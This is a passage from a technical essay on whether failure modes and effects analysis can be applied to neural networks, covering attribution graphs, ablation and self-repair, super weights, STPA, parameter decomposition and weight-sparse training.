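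Another option is to freeze attention when building the graph but not when testing it. Birardi and Paulo did this with the open model Gemma 2 2B. For each question, they grouped the features in the graph by how they responded to four or five related prompts, and gave the groups names such as "Texas" and "say Austin". They then tried to swap one answer for another. To turn a question about Dallas into one about a city in another state, they suppressed the groups for Dallas, Texas and Austin, and amplified the matching groups for the other state. They counted a swap as successful if the new answer appeared in the model's output. As a control, they changed the same number of randomly chosen features in the same layers.

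| Question | Pairs tested | Named groups | Random features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of the state containing a city | 2,450 | 72.8% | 0.7% |
| Author of the book with a character | 90 | 77.8% | 0.0% |
| Founder of the company that makes a product | 132 | 41.7% | 7.6% |
| First name of a painting's artist | 90 | 18.9% | 1.1% |

For the state capitals, choosing the features with the highest influence in the graph, regardless of their names, worked in only 4.2% of pairs. The groupings therefore contain information that the influence scores alone don't. But the percentages are for the best of up to seven combinations of groups for each pair, after a search for the right strength, and the controls had similar advantages. An FMEA needs the effect of a fault at the strength at which it occurs, which these tests don't measure. The painting result shows that a method that works well for one kind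 of question can mostly fail for another.

### Influence is not the function computed

Bushnaq and colleagues point out that an attribution graph records how strongly one node influenced another, but not the function that connects them, so nobody can compute the network's output from the graph alone. A block diagram implies such functions, but an attribution graph would lack them even if it had no error nodes and fully accounted for attention.

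Suppose two units, P and Q, each receive a contribution of 1 from feature A and 1 from feature B. P is active when its total exceeds 0.5, and Q when its total exceeds 1.5. When A and B are both active, P and Q have identical incoming connections.

| Features working | Total reaching P and Q | P (needs more than 0.5) | Q (needs more than 1.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 2 | Active | Active |
| A only | 1 | Active | Inactive |
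| B only | 1 | Active | Inactive |

If A fails, P keeps working, like a component with a backup, while Q stops, like a component that needs both of its supplies. A reliability block diagram distinguishes these two cases, but an analyst can't tell them apart from the connections in the attribution graph alone.

Estimates of influence can also be badly wrong where the network's response flattens out. Bushnaq and colleagues mention attention heads that already give almost all their weight to one word. Suppose that word has a score of 10 and the only alternative has a score of 0, so the head gives the word a weight of 0.99995. The gradient, which measures the effect of a tiny change, is about 0.000045 per unit of score. Multiplying it by 10 suggests that removing the score would lower the weight by about 0.0005, but the weight would actually fall to 0.5, a change about 1,100 times as large. The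 connection would look negligible in the worksheet, although losing it would halve the weight the head gives to that word.

Bushnaq and colleagues still use attribution graphs, with weight components as nodes, as a basic picture of how information flows. They have begun to study how those components interact inside individual neurons, but describe the results as preliminary.

### From one prompt to a general diagram

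An attribution graph covers one prompt, so each new prompt needs a new graph, whereas an engineer uses one diagram of a gas line for every failure. A graph can cover even less than a full prompt. *DifFRACT* (Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov, 2026) adapted the method to FLUX.1, a model that generates images from text by removing noise step by step. Each of its graphs explains one feature at one position in the image and one denoising step, and takes about 40 minutes to compute on a high-end graphics processor.

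The obvious general diagram would use the fixed weights between features, which don't depend on the prompt. Ameisen and colleagues tried this and ran into interference weights, which connect even features that never occur together. They corrected for this with the formula

adjusted weight = weight × (average of source strength × target strength) / (average target strength)

where the averages run over ordinary text. Many more of the strongest connections then made sense.

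But if a known-entity feature suppresses a "can't answer" feature every time, the two are never active together. The average of their product is 0, so the adjusted weight is also 0, and the filter removes the connection behind the hallucination from the general diagram. This is like leaving an interlock out of a hardware diagram because it has always worked. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that methods based on co-occurrence miss important inhibitory connections of this kind.

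They did better in a narrow domain, the 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. When they included only features active on these sums, most connections were interpretable, and the diagram was a more general version of the one for 36 + 59. They could check each feature against every sum, but no one could check a feature against every possible request for medical advice. Even so, they made numerous mistakes when labelling the addition features from ordinary text. They wonder how much worse such mistakes must be for "dozens of gradations of refusal features".

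Another obstacle is that the nodes change from prompt to prompt. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with the word "during" and found no "say 'during'" feature that was active on all of them. Features from larger dictionaries were even less general. An analyst would therefore have to group features by hand to get an item that applies to more than one prompt, which is slow and probably loses information.

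Two studies from 2026 got further by looking for the same kind of node across many inputs. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) asked whether models plan a word before they reach it. For example, after "Someone who handles financial records is", a model must write "an" if it is going to write "accountant". They computed a graph for every example in their datasets, using five open Qwen-3 models. They counted a feature as a planning feature if it was active at the last word of the prompt and either promoted the planned word or responded to it in at least five of the ten texts that activated the feature most strongly.

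When the models had answered correctly, ablating these features made "an" less likely. When they had failed, making the features five times as strong helped them get "an" right. Neither change had much effect when the correct word was "a", the more common article. The two mid-sized models had far fewer planning features active when they failed on "an" than when they succeeded. An analyst could write this as one row covering a whole class of prompts. The row would list the planned-word features being inactive when required, the features that promote "an" getting too little input, and the model writing "a accountant". Each graph is still exact only for the attention patterns and normalisation of its own input.

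Mazur and colleagues used graphs to look for the causes of systematic errors in generated images, including colours leaking between objects and wrong numbers of objects. One error was a colour prior, a tendency to give an object its usual colour whatever the prompt asks for. They tested the proposed causes on sets of prompts, and annotators judged the images without knowing which ones had changed features. Changing the features chosen from a graph corrected the colour more often than changing only the colour feature. It also destroyed the object less often than changing features that were merely active at the same time. In an FMEA, such a correction would go under compensating provisions. However, the researchers had to inspect about 2,000 features and build about 150 graphs to find their cases.

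Bushnaq and colleagues propose a condition for merging explanations of single inputs into one diagram. If the set S₁ of components explains the output on one input and S₂ explains it on another, the network restricted to both sets together must still give about the right output on each input. Without this condition, researchers could invent a separate component for every text in the training data, each built to reproduce the right output on that text alone. This explanation would fit every example but be useless for predicting a failure, because it amounts to a lookup table. The condition rules it out because the components for other texts would interfere. Bushnaq and colleagues don't yet know how strictly to enforce the condition.

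### Several circuits for one behaviour

More than one circuit may pass the same test. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, a small language model completes "< u , v" with ">", giving it a probability of 0.547. Bushnaq and colleagues found a graph of 14 components that still predicted ">" when they removed the rest in the usual way. The graph failed completely when an automatic search chose the most damaging way to remove the rest, in whole or in part. Passing this harder test required a much larger graph. Some of the 14 components were important, since ablating two of them together lowered the probability of ">" to 0.046. But an analyst who used this graph as the block diagram would have omitted most of the parts the prediction depends on.

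Méloux and colleagues (2025) studied networks that were trained on simple logical functions and were small enough to search systematically. They found that several different circuits could reproduce the same behaviour, and that one circuit could support several interpretations.

A network with four hidden units can illustrate the consequences for an FMEA. Its task is to output 1 if exactly one of two inputs, a and b, is 1. The units are

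h₁ = ReLU(a + b), h₂ = ReLU(a + b − 1), h₃ = ReLU(a − b), h₄ = ReLU(b − a)

and the output is 0.5 × (h₁ − 2h₂) + 0.5 × (h₃ + h₄). The network answers 1 if this exceeds 0.25.

| Inputs a, b | Full network | Only h₁ and h₂ | Only h₃ and h₄ | Full network without h₁ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 |

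The circuit of h₁ and h₂ gives the right answer on every input, and so does the circuit of h₃ and h₄. Each circuit needs both of its units. According to the first, the network counts the inputs and subtracts the case where both are present, while according to the second, it checks whether each input is present without the other. Both circuits fail the completeness test, because the network still answers correctly after either one is ablated.

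Suppose an analyst has found only the first circuit and writes a row for h₁. In that circuit, losing h₁ makes the output 0 every time, so the analyst predicts two wrong answers out of four. The last column shows that the full network still gets all four right, because h₃ and h₄ compensate. Language models can behave this way too. When researchers removed attention heads from a circuit that chooses the indirect object of a sentence, backup heads took over.

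## Single failures, compensation and failures with no faulty item

Backup heads matter for separability, the last of the five conditions. In an FMEA, the analyst treats each failure as the only one in the system, except when the failure is undetectable or the item is a backup or safety device. The Department of Defense also requires a list of single failure points, which are items whose failure makes the system fail because no redundancy or alternative procedure compensates for it. To compile that list for a neural network, the analyst has to know what the other parts do when one part fails.

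### Ablation as a postulated failure

An engineer who writes "valve stays closed" assumes a failure without causing one, whereas researchers can make a component of a neural network fail by ablating it. Zero ablation is like a component that has stopped working. Mean ablation is like a gauge stuck at its usual reading, and resample ablation, which substitutes the component's output on some other text, is like a gauge showing another day's reading.

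These can have very different effects on the same part. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, had language models judge whether statements were true. Each true statement had a false partner that differed in a single fact. For a neuron that distinguishes the two, they measure an ablation by its dose:

λ = 2(m − v) / Δ

Here v is the value the researcher forces on the neuron, m is the midpoint between its values on the two statements, and Δ is its value on the partner minus its value on the current statement. At λ = 1 the neuron has its normal value. At λ = 0 it carries no information about which of the two statements the model is reading, and at λ = −1 it has its value on the partner.

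Suppose the neuron's average over many statements is 4.5, and its value on a randomly chosen text is 5.

| Value on the true and the false statement | Dose from zero ablation | Dose from mean ablation | Dose from resample ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 and 2 | −2 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 4.2 and 3.8 | −20 | 2.5 | 5 |

None of these doses is 0, so none of the ablations simply removes the signal. In the first pair, zero ablation sends the signal for "false" at twice its normal strength. In the second, mean ablation strengthens the signal for "true". Recording any of these results under "loss of output" would misdescribe the failure.

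Normalisation adds another distortion. Before its final step, a transformer divides the residual stream by a factor S that is proportional to the stream's length. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, show that removing an attention head usually shortens the stream. The model then divides by a smaller number S′, which strengthens everything that remains. They measure the result on the logit, the score that the model gives to a token before it converts scores into probabilities:

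change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × (change in the head's own contribution)

If the correct token has a logit of 10, the head contributed 0.15 of it, and S/S′ is 1.02, the logit changes by 0.2 − 0.153 = +0.047. The model becomes slightly more confident in the right answer after losing a head that supported it. Rushing and Nanda examined one head in Pythia-160M on the 2% of tokens where it contributed most. The factor shrank on 91% of these tokens with resample ablation, 99% with mean ablation and 100% with zero ablation.

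### How language models compensate

Researchers discovered backup heads in GPT-2 small while studying sentences such as "After Anna and Tom arrived at the café, Tom handed a menu to". The model should continue with "Anna", the indirect object. Attention heads called name movers copy that name to the end of the sentence. When the researchers ablated them, backup name movers added more to the score of "Anna", and other heads that normally lower that score lowered it less. The researchers suspected that this came from dropout, which switches off random units during training so that the network learns not to depend on any one of them.

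In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found the same behaviour in a model trained without dropout, a 7-billion-parameter version of Google DeepMind's Chinchilla. They used 1,209 prompts about facts, such as which sport a baseball player plays. For each layer, they compared the direct and total effects on the logit of the model's preferred answer. The direct effect is what the layer itself adds to that logit, with everything else held fixed. The total effect is how much the logit changes when researchers ablate the layer and let the later layers respond.

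For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, even though one would expect ablation to also harm the layers that depend on the missing output. In one example, ablating attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute more. Late layers of neurons that normally lower the preferred answer's logit also lowered it less. In the middle layers, these two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

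Rushing and Nanda repeated the test on single attention heads and ordinary text, including a million tokens for Pythia-1B. They define self-repair as the change in the logit minus the change in the head's direct effect. If a head adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit but removing it lowers that logit by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.3. Many heads in the later layers of several model families showed self-repair, but it was incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. For some tokens, the model more than made up the loss. They attribute perhaps 30% of the self-repair to normalisation, and part of the rest to small sets of neurons that differ between prompts. They doubt that a single mechanism explains it.

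Ahmad and colleagues argue that a simple rule explains most of it. For the four models in their experiment, one or two neurons carried 53 to 57% of the preference for the right verdict. They varied the dose to these neurons and measured how much later parts of the network supported that verdict. Within the normal range, from λ = −1 to 1, the support roughly followed a straight line:

support = own + γ × λ

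Suppose a later neuron has own = 0.5 and γ = −1.5. In the intact model, where λ is 1, its support is −1, so it opposes the verdict. When the signal disappears and λ falls to 0, its support is +0.5. A researcher who compared only these two states would conclude that the neuron had started acting as a backup. According to Ahmad and colleagues, it was already a counterweight to the signal, and the ablation only removed that signal.

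They tested 81 later directions, chosen because they promote or suppress words such as "true" and "lie". The slope γ differed reliably from zero in 68 of them, and 52 of these were counterweights. In GPT-2's indirect-object circuit, seven of the ten heads their intervention could reach followed the rule, and all seven were counterweights. The evidence for large models comes from one task with a one-word answer.

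Several mechanisms may contribute to compensation in GPT-2 XL. In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026), researchers ablated ten "retrieval heads", which fetch information from earlier in the text, and the rest of the model offset 0.97 logits of the resulting drop in the answer's margin. Heads that normally suppress the retrieved answer accounted for 0.32 by suppressing it less, and the other remaining components accounted for 0.51, which leaves about 0.14 for normalisation. Some recovery also occurred in a smaller model when the researchers stored the heads' weights at very low precision instead of deleting the heads, a fault closer to degraded output than to complete loss.

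If the counterweight account is right, separability partly holds, because the other parts follow the same rule when one part fails, much as a pressure regulator opens further when the supply drops. Ahmad and colleagues could also use the weights alone to predict roughly which directions would respond most strongly, with rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82 across the four models. An analyst could use such a ranking to list likely compensators before running any ablation, although it doesn't show whether a direction will oppose the signal or reinforce it.

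### When an ablation changes little

McGrath and colleagues warn against concluding that a component is unimportant because ablating it has little effect. They add that more important components may be more robust to ablation. The four-unit network from the discussion of circuits, which has one route through h₁ and h₂ and another through h₃ and h₄, shows how that conclusion misleads an analyst.

| Units ablated | Wrong answers |
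|---|---|
| h₁ | None |
| h₂ | When both inputs are 1 |
| h₃ | None |
| h₄ | None |
| h₁ and h₃ | When only the first input is 1 |
| h₁ and h₄ | When only the second input is 1 |
| h₁ and h₂ | None |

Only h₂ is a single failure point. An analyst who ablated one unit at a time could dismiss the other three as unnecessary, but losing h₁ together with h₃ or h₄ produces a wrong answer. In the last row, losing h₁ cancels the harm from losing h₂. Losing two units can therefore be better or worse than the single-failure rows suggest, and the analyst can't predict which from those rows.

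In an FMEA, the analyst can record what the unit normally contributes as its local effect, the result of the ablation as its end effect, and the parts that compensated for its loss as compensating provisions. A large direct effect with a small total effect is then a sign of redundancy, and the analyst also has to examine the compensating parts. Engineers can rely on a backup pump because they know when it will start. An analyst can rely much less on compensation in a neural network, since Rushing and Nanda found that the same head can be well compensated on one token and hardly at all on the next.

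It is also unclear how much compensation matters outside experiments. McGrath and colleagues point out that it protects a model against a kind of damage that doesn't occur in use, and they can only conjecture why training produces it. A learned feature that misfires is active on the wrong input rather than missing, so an analyst can't assume that the parts that respond to an ablation will also respond to a misfire.

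### Single weights and guarantees

In some networks, a single weight can be a single failure point. Yu and colleagues found that removing one of these "super weights" can ruin a language model. *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (2026) confirms that such weights are critical in the open models OLMo-1B and OLMo-7B. But setting the largest weights of Gemma-2-9B-it to zero did no harm, so an analyst can't find super weights just by looking for large weights. Yu and colleagues instead looked for unusually large spikes in the activations.

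A super weight would be easy to list as a single failure point. It has a fixed address, its failure has a clear end effect, and an engineer can protect the memory cell that holds it. As with other memory cells, its row in the analysis would cover only damage to the stored number.

For some networks, engineers can calculate how much damage is tolerable without testing any combination of failures. *When Neurons Fail* considers a network with one layer whose neurons output values between 0 and 1. Suppose the task allows an error of ε, and the intact network has an error of at most ε′. The network tolerates the loss of any N neurons as long as

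N ≤ (ε − ε′) / w

where w is the largest weight from a neuron to the output. If the allowed error is 0.1, the network's own error is 0.04 and w is 0.01, any six neurons can fail. If a single weight is 0.1 instead, the formula gives 0.6, so the guarantee doesn't cover the loss of even one neuron. A network with no more neurons than the task requires can't lose any.

The guarantee weakens with depth, because every later layer can multiply an error. Take a network with three layers of 1,000 neurons, a largest weight of 0.05 everywhere, and a standard activation function whose slope is at most 0.25. Losing one neuron in the last layer changes the output by at most 0.05. Losing one in the first layer allows a change of up to

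0.05 × (0.25 × 1,000 × 0.05)² ≈ 7.8

which says nothing useful about an output that should lie between 0 and 1. If a faulty neuron can send arbitrarily large values, the network can't tolerate even one. Most language models use activation functions without an upper limit, and they also have attention heads, so these theorems don't apply to them directly.

### How many combinations there are

Without such a guarantee, the analyst has to test combinations. A dictionary with 16,384 features, which is small by current standards, contains

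16,384 × 16,383 / 2 = 134,209,536

pairs. At one second per pair, testing them all on a single prompt would take more than four years. If each feature can fail in the six ways on the Department of Defense's list, there are 36 combinations for each pair and about 4.8 billion tests. There are also 733 billion groups of three. For the 16 million features that OpenAI's researchers extracted from GPT-4, the number of pairs is about 128 trillion.

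Most features are inactive on any given token, which reduces the number of pairs to test. If 32 features are active, only 496 pairs of them can fail together by becoming inactive. But any inactive feature could also fail by becoming active when it shouldn't, which adds many more pairs. The analyst could test only pairs that an attribution graph or the weights connect, but this might miss pairs that interact through a route the graph omits.

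Hardware engineers can mostly analyze failures one at a time because they can usually detect and repair one before a second occurs. They need to consider a second failure only where the first would stay hidden. When one feature in a chatbot stops responding to its concept, nobody notices unless someone has built a monitor for it. Almost every row in an FMEA of learned features would therefore fall under this exception, and the analysis could become unmanageable. A reliable monitor on each critical feature would let engineers analyze those features one failure at a time.

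### When every unit does what it learned

Testing every pair of failures would still miss cases in which the model fails but no component does. A program could check all 16,384 features of a dictionary and find each one active on the right inputs at its usual strength, even though the model gave a dangerous answer. Khlaaf's objection that FMEA misses failures of the whole system applies most strongly here. Interference between overlapping directions is one cause of such failures, as when the model failed to refuse the dangerous request in French.

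Conflicting goals can also cause a failure with no faulty item. Suppose a health chatbot has learned to comfort anxious users and to send people with warning signs to a doctor. One set of features adds 3 to the score for a comforting answer when the user sounds frightened. Another adds 2 to the score for an urgent warning when the user describes symptoms of a heart attack. The model gives the answer with the higher score, so if the scores are otherwise equal, a frightened user who describes these symptoms gets comfort instead of a warning.

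| User's message | Comfort | Warning | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frightened, no dangerous symptoms | 3 | 0 | Comfort |
| Calm, symptoms of a heart attack | 0 | 2 | Warning |
| Frightened, symptoms of a heart attack | 3 | 2 | Comfort |

In the last row, both sets of features respond correctly and the user stays at home. An analyst who studied only the warning features would find that they produce a warning whenever a calm user describes the symptoms.

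An unfamiliar input can have a similar result. Suppose a car's vision network learned to recognise pedestrians from images of people standing or walking, and is now given an image of someone lying in the road. The detector for upright figures is correctly inactive and the detector for low objects is correctly active, but the car treats the person as debris.

Some item arguably failed in each case. The standard defines an item's function by what the system needs from it, so the warning features should have scored above 3, and the car's detectors should have covered people in any position. An analyst can write both rows after the accident. To write the row for the warning features beforehand, the analyst would have had to know that fear and a heart attack can occur together and that comfort outweighs warning when they do, which no study of a single item would reveal.

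### Starting from interactions

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) is a method for finding hazards of this kind. NASA's space programme and the nuclear and aviation industries have used it. Instead of asking how each part can fail, analysts ask how the parts, the operators and the organisation control one another, and when that control becomes unsafe. Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2022), in *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm*, describe four steps, which an analyst could apply to the health chatbot like this:

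1. Define the losses to prevent and the hazards that lead to them. Here the loss is a user who dies for lack of treatment.
2. Draw the control structure, with the actions that each controller takes and the feedback it receives. The chatbot influences the user through its replies, and it learns about the user's condition only from the next message.
3. Look for unsafe control actions. An action can be missing, wrong for the situation, badly timed, or stopped too soon or continued too long. A comforting reply to someone with symptoms of a heart attack is wrong for the situation.
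4. Work out how each unsafe action could come about. The chatbot might weigh comfort above warning, or a user who feels reassured might close the chat, so that the chatbot never learns that the pain got worse.

In the fourth step, the analyst identifies the conflict between comfort and warning without needing to find a broken part. The method also covers the lost feedback, which lies outside the network.

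The main evidence on how the two methods compare for machine learning comes from Rismani and colleagues, who interviewed 30 people from six companies whose work involved the social and ethical risks of machine learning systems. The interviewer explained each method in about five minutes, using a car tyre as the example for FMEA and a surgical technique for STPA, and then discussed it with the participant for ten. The participants had no expertise in safety engineering and nobody carried out either analysis, so the study records only first impressions and can't show which method finds more failures.

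The participants saw the methods as complementary. They liked FMEA's ordered steps but noticed that it gives no systematic way to consider how people interact with the system. They valued STPA for starting from the people affected, though they expected it to require more training and more cooperation between teams. Several doubted that either method would work for a model with no defined use, such as a large language model.

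Participants also had trouble applying either method inside the model. One research scientist said that functions in large models are in distributed representations where "the boundaries are not there anymore". Participants found it just as hard to draw a control structure for a model as to list its functions. STPA removes the need for a faulty item, but an analyst who wants to know why the chatbot puts comfort before warning still needs a way to divide the network.

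### FMEA as one method among several

A common reply is that nobody should expect FMEA to find failures that have no faulty item. The Department of Defense's procedure supports this. It requires contractors to coordinate the analysis with separate programmes for safety, reliability and maintenance, which use its results. It also requires them to identify multiple failures that could be catastrophic or critical, but it offers no systematic way to search for them. Khlaaf similarly accepts FMEA for component defects as part of a broader assessment.

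This reply is sound, within limits. An FMEA of learned features could list failures that begin in single features, and STPA or a similar analysis could cover unsafe interactions. The analyst could not then claim that the worksheet alone covers the system, but engineers seldom claim this for hardware either.

Compensation is harder to leave to another method, because the failure begins in a single item. If an analyst ablates a feature, sees little change because other components compensate, and records a minor end effect, the error is in the FMEA itself. A safety programme that relies on the worksheet for component failures will then contain the same error.

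## Decomposing the weights and training networks to have separable parts

Most of the items considered so far come from activations, which are the results of a network's computation. Some researchers look for items in the weights instead, because the weights carry out that computation and stay the same for every input. Parameter decomposition splits the weights of a finished network into simple components that add up to the original weights. Other researchers train new networks under constraints that keep their parts separate from the start.

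### Splitting a weight matrix into components

The weights between two points in a network form a matrix W, which turns an activation x into the output Wx. Parameter decomposition rewrites W as many components and a remainder Δ:

Wx = (v₁ · x) u₁ + (v₂ · x) u₂ + … + Δx

Each component has a read direction v and a write direction u. It measures how far the activation points along v and adds that multiple of u to the output. The researchers define Δ as whatever the components leave out, so the sum is always exact. The version that Bushnaq and colleagues applied to a language model trains the components as follows:

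1. Estimate importance. A second network reads the activations and gives each component a number g between 0 and 1 at every token. A 0 means that removing the component there should not change the model's output, and a 1 means that the output depends on it.
2. Penalise use. The loss rises with the sum of these numbers, so training favours explanations with few important components per token.
3. Weaken everything else. The program multiplies each component by a number between its g and 1. Components with g = 1 stay intact, while those with g = 0 can end up anywhere from fully on to fully off. Some of these multipliers are random, and others come from a search for the most damaging combination.
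4. Compare. The loss also rises with the KL divergence between the weakened model's predictions and the original ones.
5. Shrink the remainder. Δ always has an importance of 0, and a further penalty keeps it small.

Another penalty discourages components that do several jobs. The penalty for a component that is important on N tokens in a batch is N × log₂(1 + N). If one component does two unrelated jobs, each on 100 tokens, its penalty is 200 × log₂ 201 ≈ 1,530. Two separate components would have a total penalty of 2 × 100 × log₂ 101 ≈ 1,330, so splitting the jobs lowers the loss.

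The method took this form over three versions. In *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025), each component was as large as the whole network, and the method used gradients to estimate which components the network used most on a given input. It then kept only the components with the highest estimates, according to *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025). *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) reported that this approach took a lot of computation and was sensitive to its settings, and introduced the smaller components, the learned importance and the random weakening. Both 2025 versions were applied mainly to toy models. The 2026 version added the search for damaging combinations and the penalty on frequent use.

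### A decomposed language model

The language model has four layers and 67 million parameters, about 28 million of which lie outside the table that converts between tokens and vectors. Bushnaq and colleagues left that table whole and split the other 24 matrices into 38,912 components, of which 9,972 remained in use after training. Processing a token required 205 of these on average.

| What the model runs on | Loss | Share of the original training that reaches this loss |
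|---|---|---|
| Original weights | 2.71 | 100% |
| All components, without the remainder | 2.72 | 82% |
| Components randomly weakened where unimportant | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only components with an importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |

The components and Δ together meet the coverage condition because they account for every weight in the 24 matrices. The short list of components for a single token is less complete. Running the model on that list alone raises the loss by 0.23, which lowers the probability of the correct token by about 21% (geometric mean). This still compares well with the GPT-4 autoencoder, which replaced a single layer and left the model with the loss of one trained on 10% of the compute, although the models differ too much in size to compare closely.

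The third step of the method is the most attractive for an FMEA. A component with an importance of 0 should be able to fail, wholly or partly, alone or together with any other unimportant components, without affecting the output. The analyst could then limit the search for double failures on a token to the 205 important components, which form 20,910 pairs, compared with about 50 million pairs for all the components in use.

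The trained model has this property only partly. Bushnaq and colleagues searched for the most damaging way to weaken the supposedly unimportant components. The KL divergence from the original predictions was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching, 3.8 after 80 steps and 40 after 320 steps, by which point the output had nothing to do with the original. They don't consider complete resistance desirable, because a strong enough search can exploit tiny interference effects that would never matter in practice. But they haven't settled how much resistance is enough, so an analyst couldn't state which combinations are safe to ignore.

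The components do give the analyst items that a block diagram lacks. In the second attention layer, one query component and one key component together make the model attend to recent words. Both have weights in every head, and ablating the query component greatly reduced attention to recent words. An analyst who listed heads as items would have to enter this one job in several rows.

A second example gives an almost complete row of the analysis. The model predicts "her" after "The princess lost" with a probability of 0.586. One group of components carries the information that the princess is female from "princess" to "lost", and another responds to the verb and promotes a pronoun. Ablating a single component in the last attention layer changed the model's top prediction to "his". The failure mode is the loss of that component's output, and the end effect is the wrong pronoun. Results for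 "The prince lost" suggest that the model uses "his" by default unless something contradicts it, which would explain why the ablated model predicts "his". However, 150 components contribute to the "her" prediction, and Bushnaq and colleagues explained only a few of them.

They also tried to change the model's behaviour by hand. One component is important on the first character of an emoticon, such as the colon in ":)". They replaced its write direction so that the model would complete every emoticon as a surprised face, ":o". This worked, but a conventional fine-tuning method trained on 947 examples did the same with fewer side effects. They had picked the task because it seemed to involve few components. As a compensating provision, the edit would be most useful for a failure with few examples to train on.

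Bushnaq and colleagues list several limitations. The model is small, the importance network sorts components too crudely into important and unimportant, and nobody has a general measure of how simple a component is. Components that work together across matrices should be grouped into one larger part, but the grouping procedure considers only components that are important on the same token. The attribution graphs show influence between components but not the function computed.

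### Whether an exact sum gives identity and function

An exact sum guarantees very little about the individual terms. Suppose a layer passes its two input numbers on unchanged. Its matrix can be split into two terms with read directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), or into two terms with read directions (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71). Each term's write direction is the same as its read direction, and both splits add up exactly to the matrix, apart from rounding.

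| Activation | Components needed in the first split | Components needed in the second split |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 2 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 2 |
| (0.71, 0.71) | 2 | 1 |

If real inputs always produce (1, 0) or (0, 1), the penalty on use favours the first split. If the activations are spread evenly in all directions, nearly every activation needs two components in either split, so the penalty favours neither. The items then depend on the starting values, as they did for learned features that shared a plane.

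Experiments with different seeds suggest that this happens in practice. Bushnaq and colleagues matched each component from one run with the most similar component in another run. The average cosine similarity was 0.52 for read directions and 0.48 for write directions, compared with 0.13 for untrained components. When both directions had to match, it fell to 0.28. Transcoders trained in the usual way scored higher, at 0.81 for per-layer transcoders and 0.61 for cross-layer ones. Bushnaq and colleagues doubt that a single correct decomposition exists. Many sets of components may describe the same network equally faithfully.

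The number of components is much more stable than their directions. Bushnaq and colleagues varied the number of available components from half to four times the number in their main run, and between 6,500 and 7,000 were active each time. Only 2.7% of components in the smallest decomposition had more than one match in the largest, whereas 57% of the features in a small per-layer transcoder had several matches in a larger one. Weight components therefore do not seem to split in the way that makes a dictionary's list of features depend on its size.

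Freezing one decomposition would keep the component numbering fixed, as it does for a dictionary. It would also help after fine-tuning, because the old components plus a new remainder still add up exactly to the new weights, so the change in the remainder equals the change in the matrix. An analyst could therefore find the most altered matrices without running any text through the model. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest decomposing the change itself, but have not yet tried it.

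The entries in the function column are still inferences. A language model wrote the labels after seeing up to 30 texts on which each component was important, and some labels missed patterns that the researchers found by hand. One component in the princess example is active on female names and also in scientific text. In some runs, other components seemed to do two unrelated jobs, depending on whether the activation pointed along the read direction or against it.

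Larger models may be harder to decompose. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, tested the method on one matrix of Gemma-2-2B. They showed a language model four texts on which a component was active and one text from a different component, and asked it to pick the odd one out. It was right 20% of the time, which is no better than guessing, compared with 62% for components found by their own method. They were testing a competitor's method on a single matrix, so the result is weak evidence about what the method could achieve with more tuning.

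Cao and colleagues tie each component to a learned feature, so that the component is on exactly when the feature is active. This gives the component a clearer function, to the extent that the feature has one. But their loss only requires the active components to reproduce the matrix's output on ordinary text. Nothing makes all the components add up to the matrix, so the analyst has no guarantee that they cover all of it.

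### Decomposing only the critical behaviour

An FMEA can go into more detail where failures are more dangerous. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (Vigouroux and Sharkey, 2026) offers a way to do this when decomposing weights. The method trains components to explain the model's output on a chosen set of target inputs and leaves the rest of the weights in one large remainder. Training keeps the remainder fully on for other text and adversarially weakens it on the target inputs, so the components have to explain the output on those inputs without it.

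A decomposition of the same four-layer model targeted at CSS, the language that sets the appearance of web pages, took about 7% of the computing power of the full decomposition and produced 1,638 components. A model running on these components alone predicted CSS roughly as the original did, with a KL divergence of about 0.6, compared with at least 2 on every other language.

A smaller test targeted two lines of Python, "import numpy as" and "import pandas as", which programmers conventionally complete with "np" and "pd". Two runs with different seeds agreed closely, unlike runs of the full decomposition. Vigouroux and Sharkey also checked whether the components for each line add up to those for both lines together. Of the 77 components found for both lines together, 69 had a strong match in the decompositions of the separate lines. In a larger model with 12 layers, ablating the components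 specific to these lines removed the completions with almost no effect on other text. Swapping the write directions of selected components made the model complete "numpy" with "pd" and "pandas" with "np".

An analyst could try the same method with dangerous requests as the target. The better agreement between seeds would help to identify components consistently, though the evidence for it so far comes from only two memorised phrases. The analysis would cover only the behaviour that the chosen inputs bring out, so an attack unlike any of them could work through the remainder.

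Vigouroux and Sharkey also warn that the method may lose redundant mechanisms, because a few of them can recreate the behaviour. The analyst would then overlook backups, as with h₃ and h₄ in the four-unit network.

### Training networks with few connections

Developers could train a network to have separable parts instead of searching for them in a finished network. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) did this at OpenAI with small models trained on Python code, in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. After each training step, they kept the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero, leaving about 1 weight in 1,000 in the sparsest models. A neuron with few connections can't easily spread a concept over many other neurons, which should reduce the mixing of concepts that makes ordinary neurons poor items for the analysis.

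The researchers wrote 20 simple tasks, such as choosing a single or double quotation mark to close a piece of text. For each task, they removed units, fixing each at its average value, until they had the smallest circuit that still performed well. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same overall loss, and they held up in tests of faithfulness and completeness.

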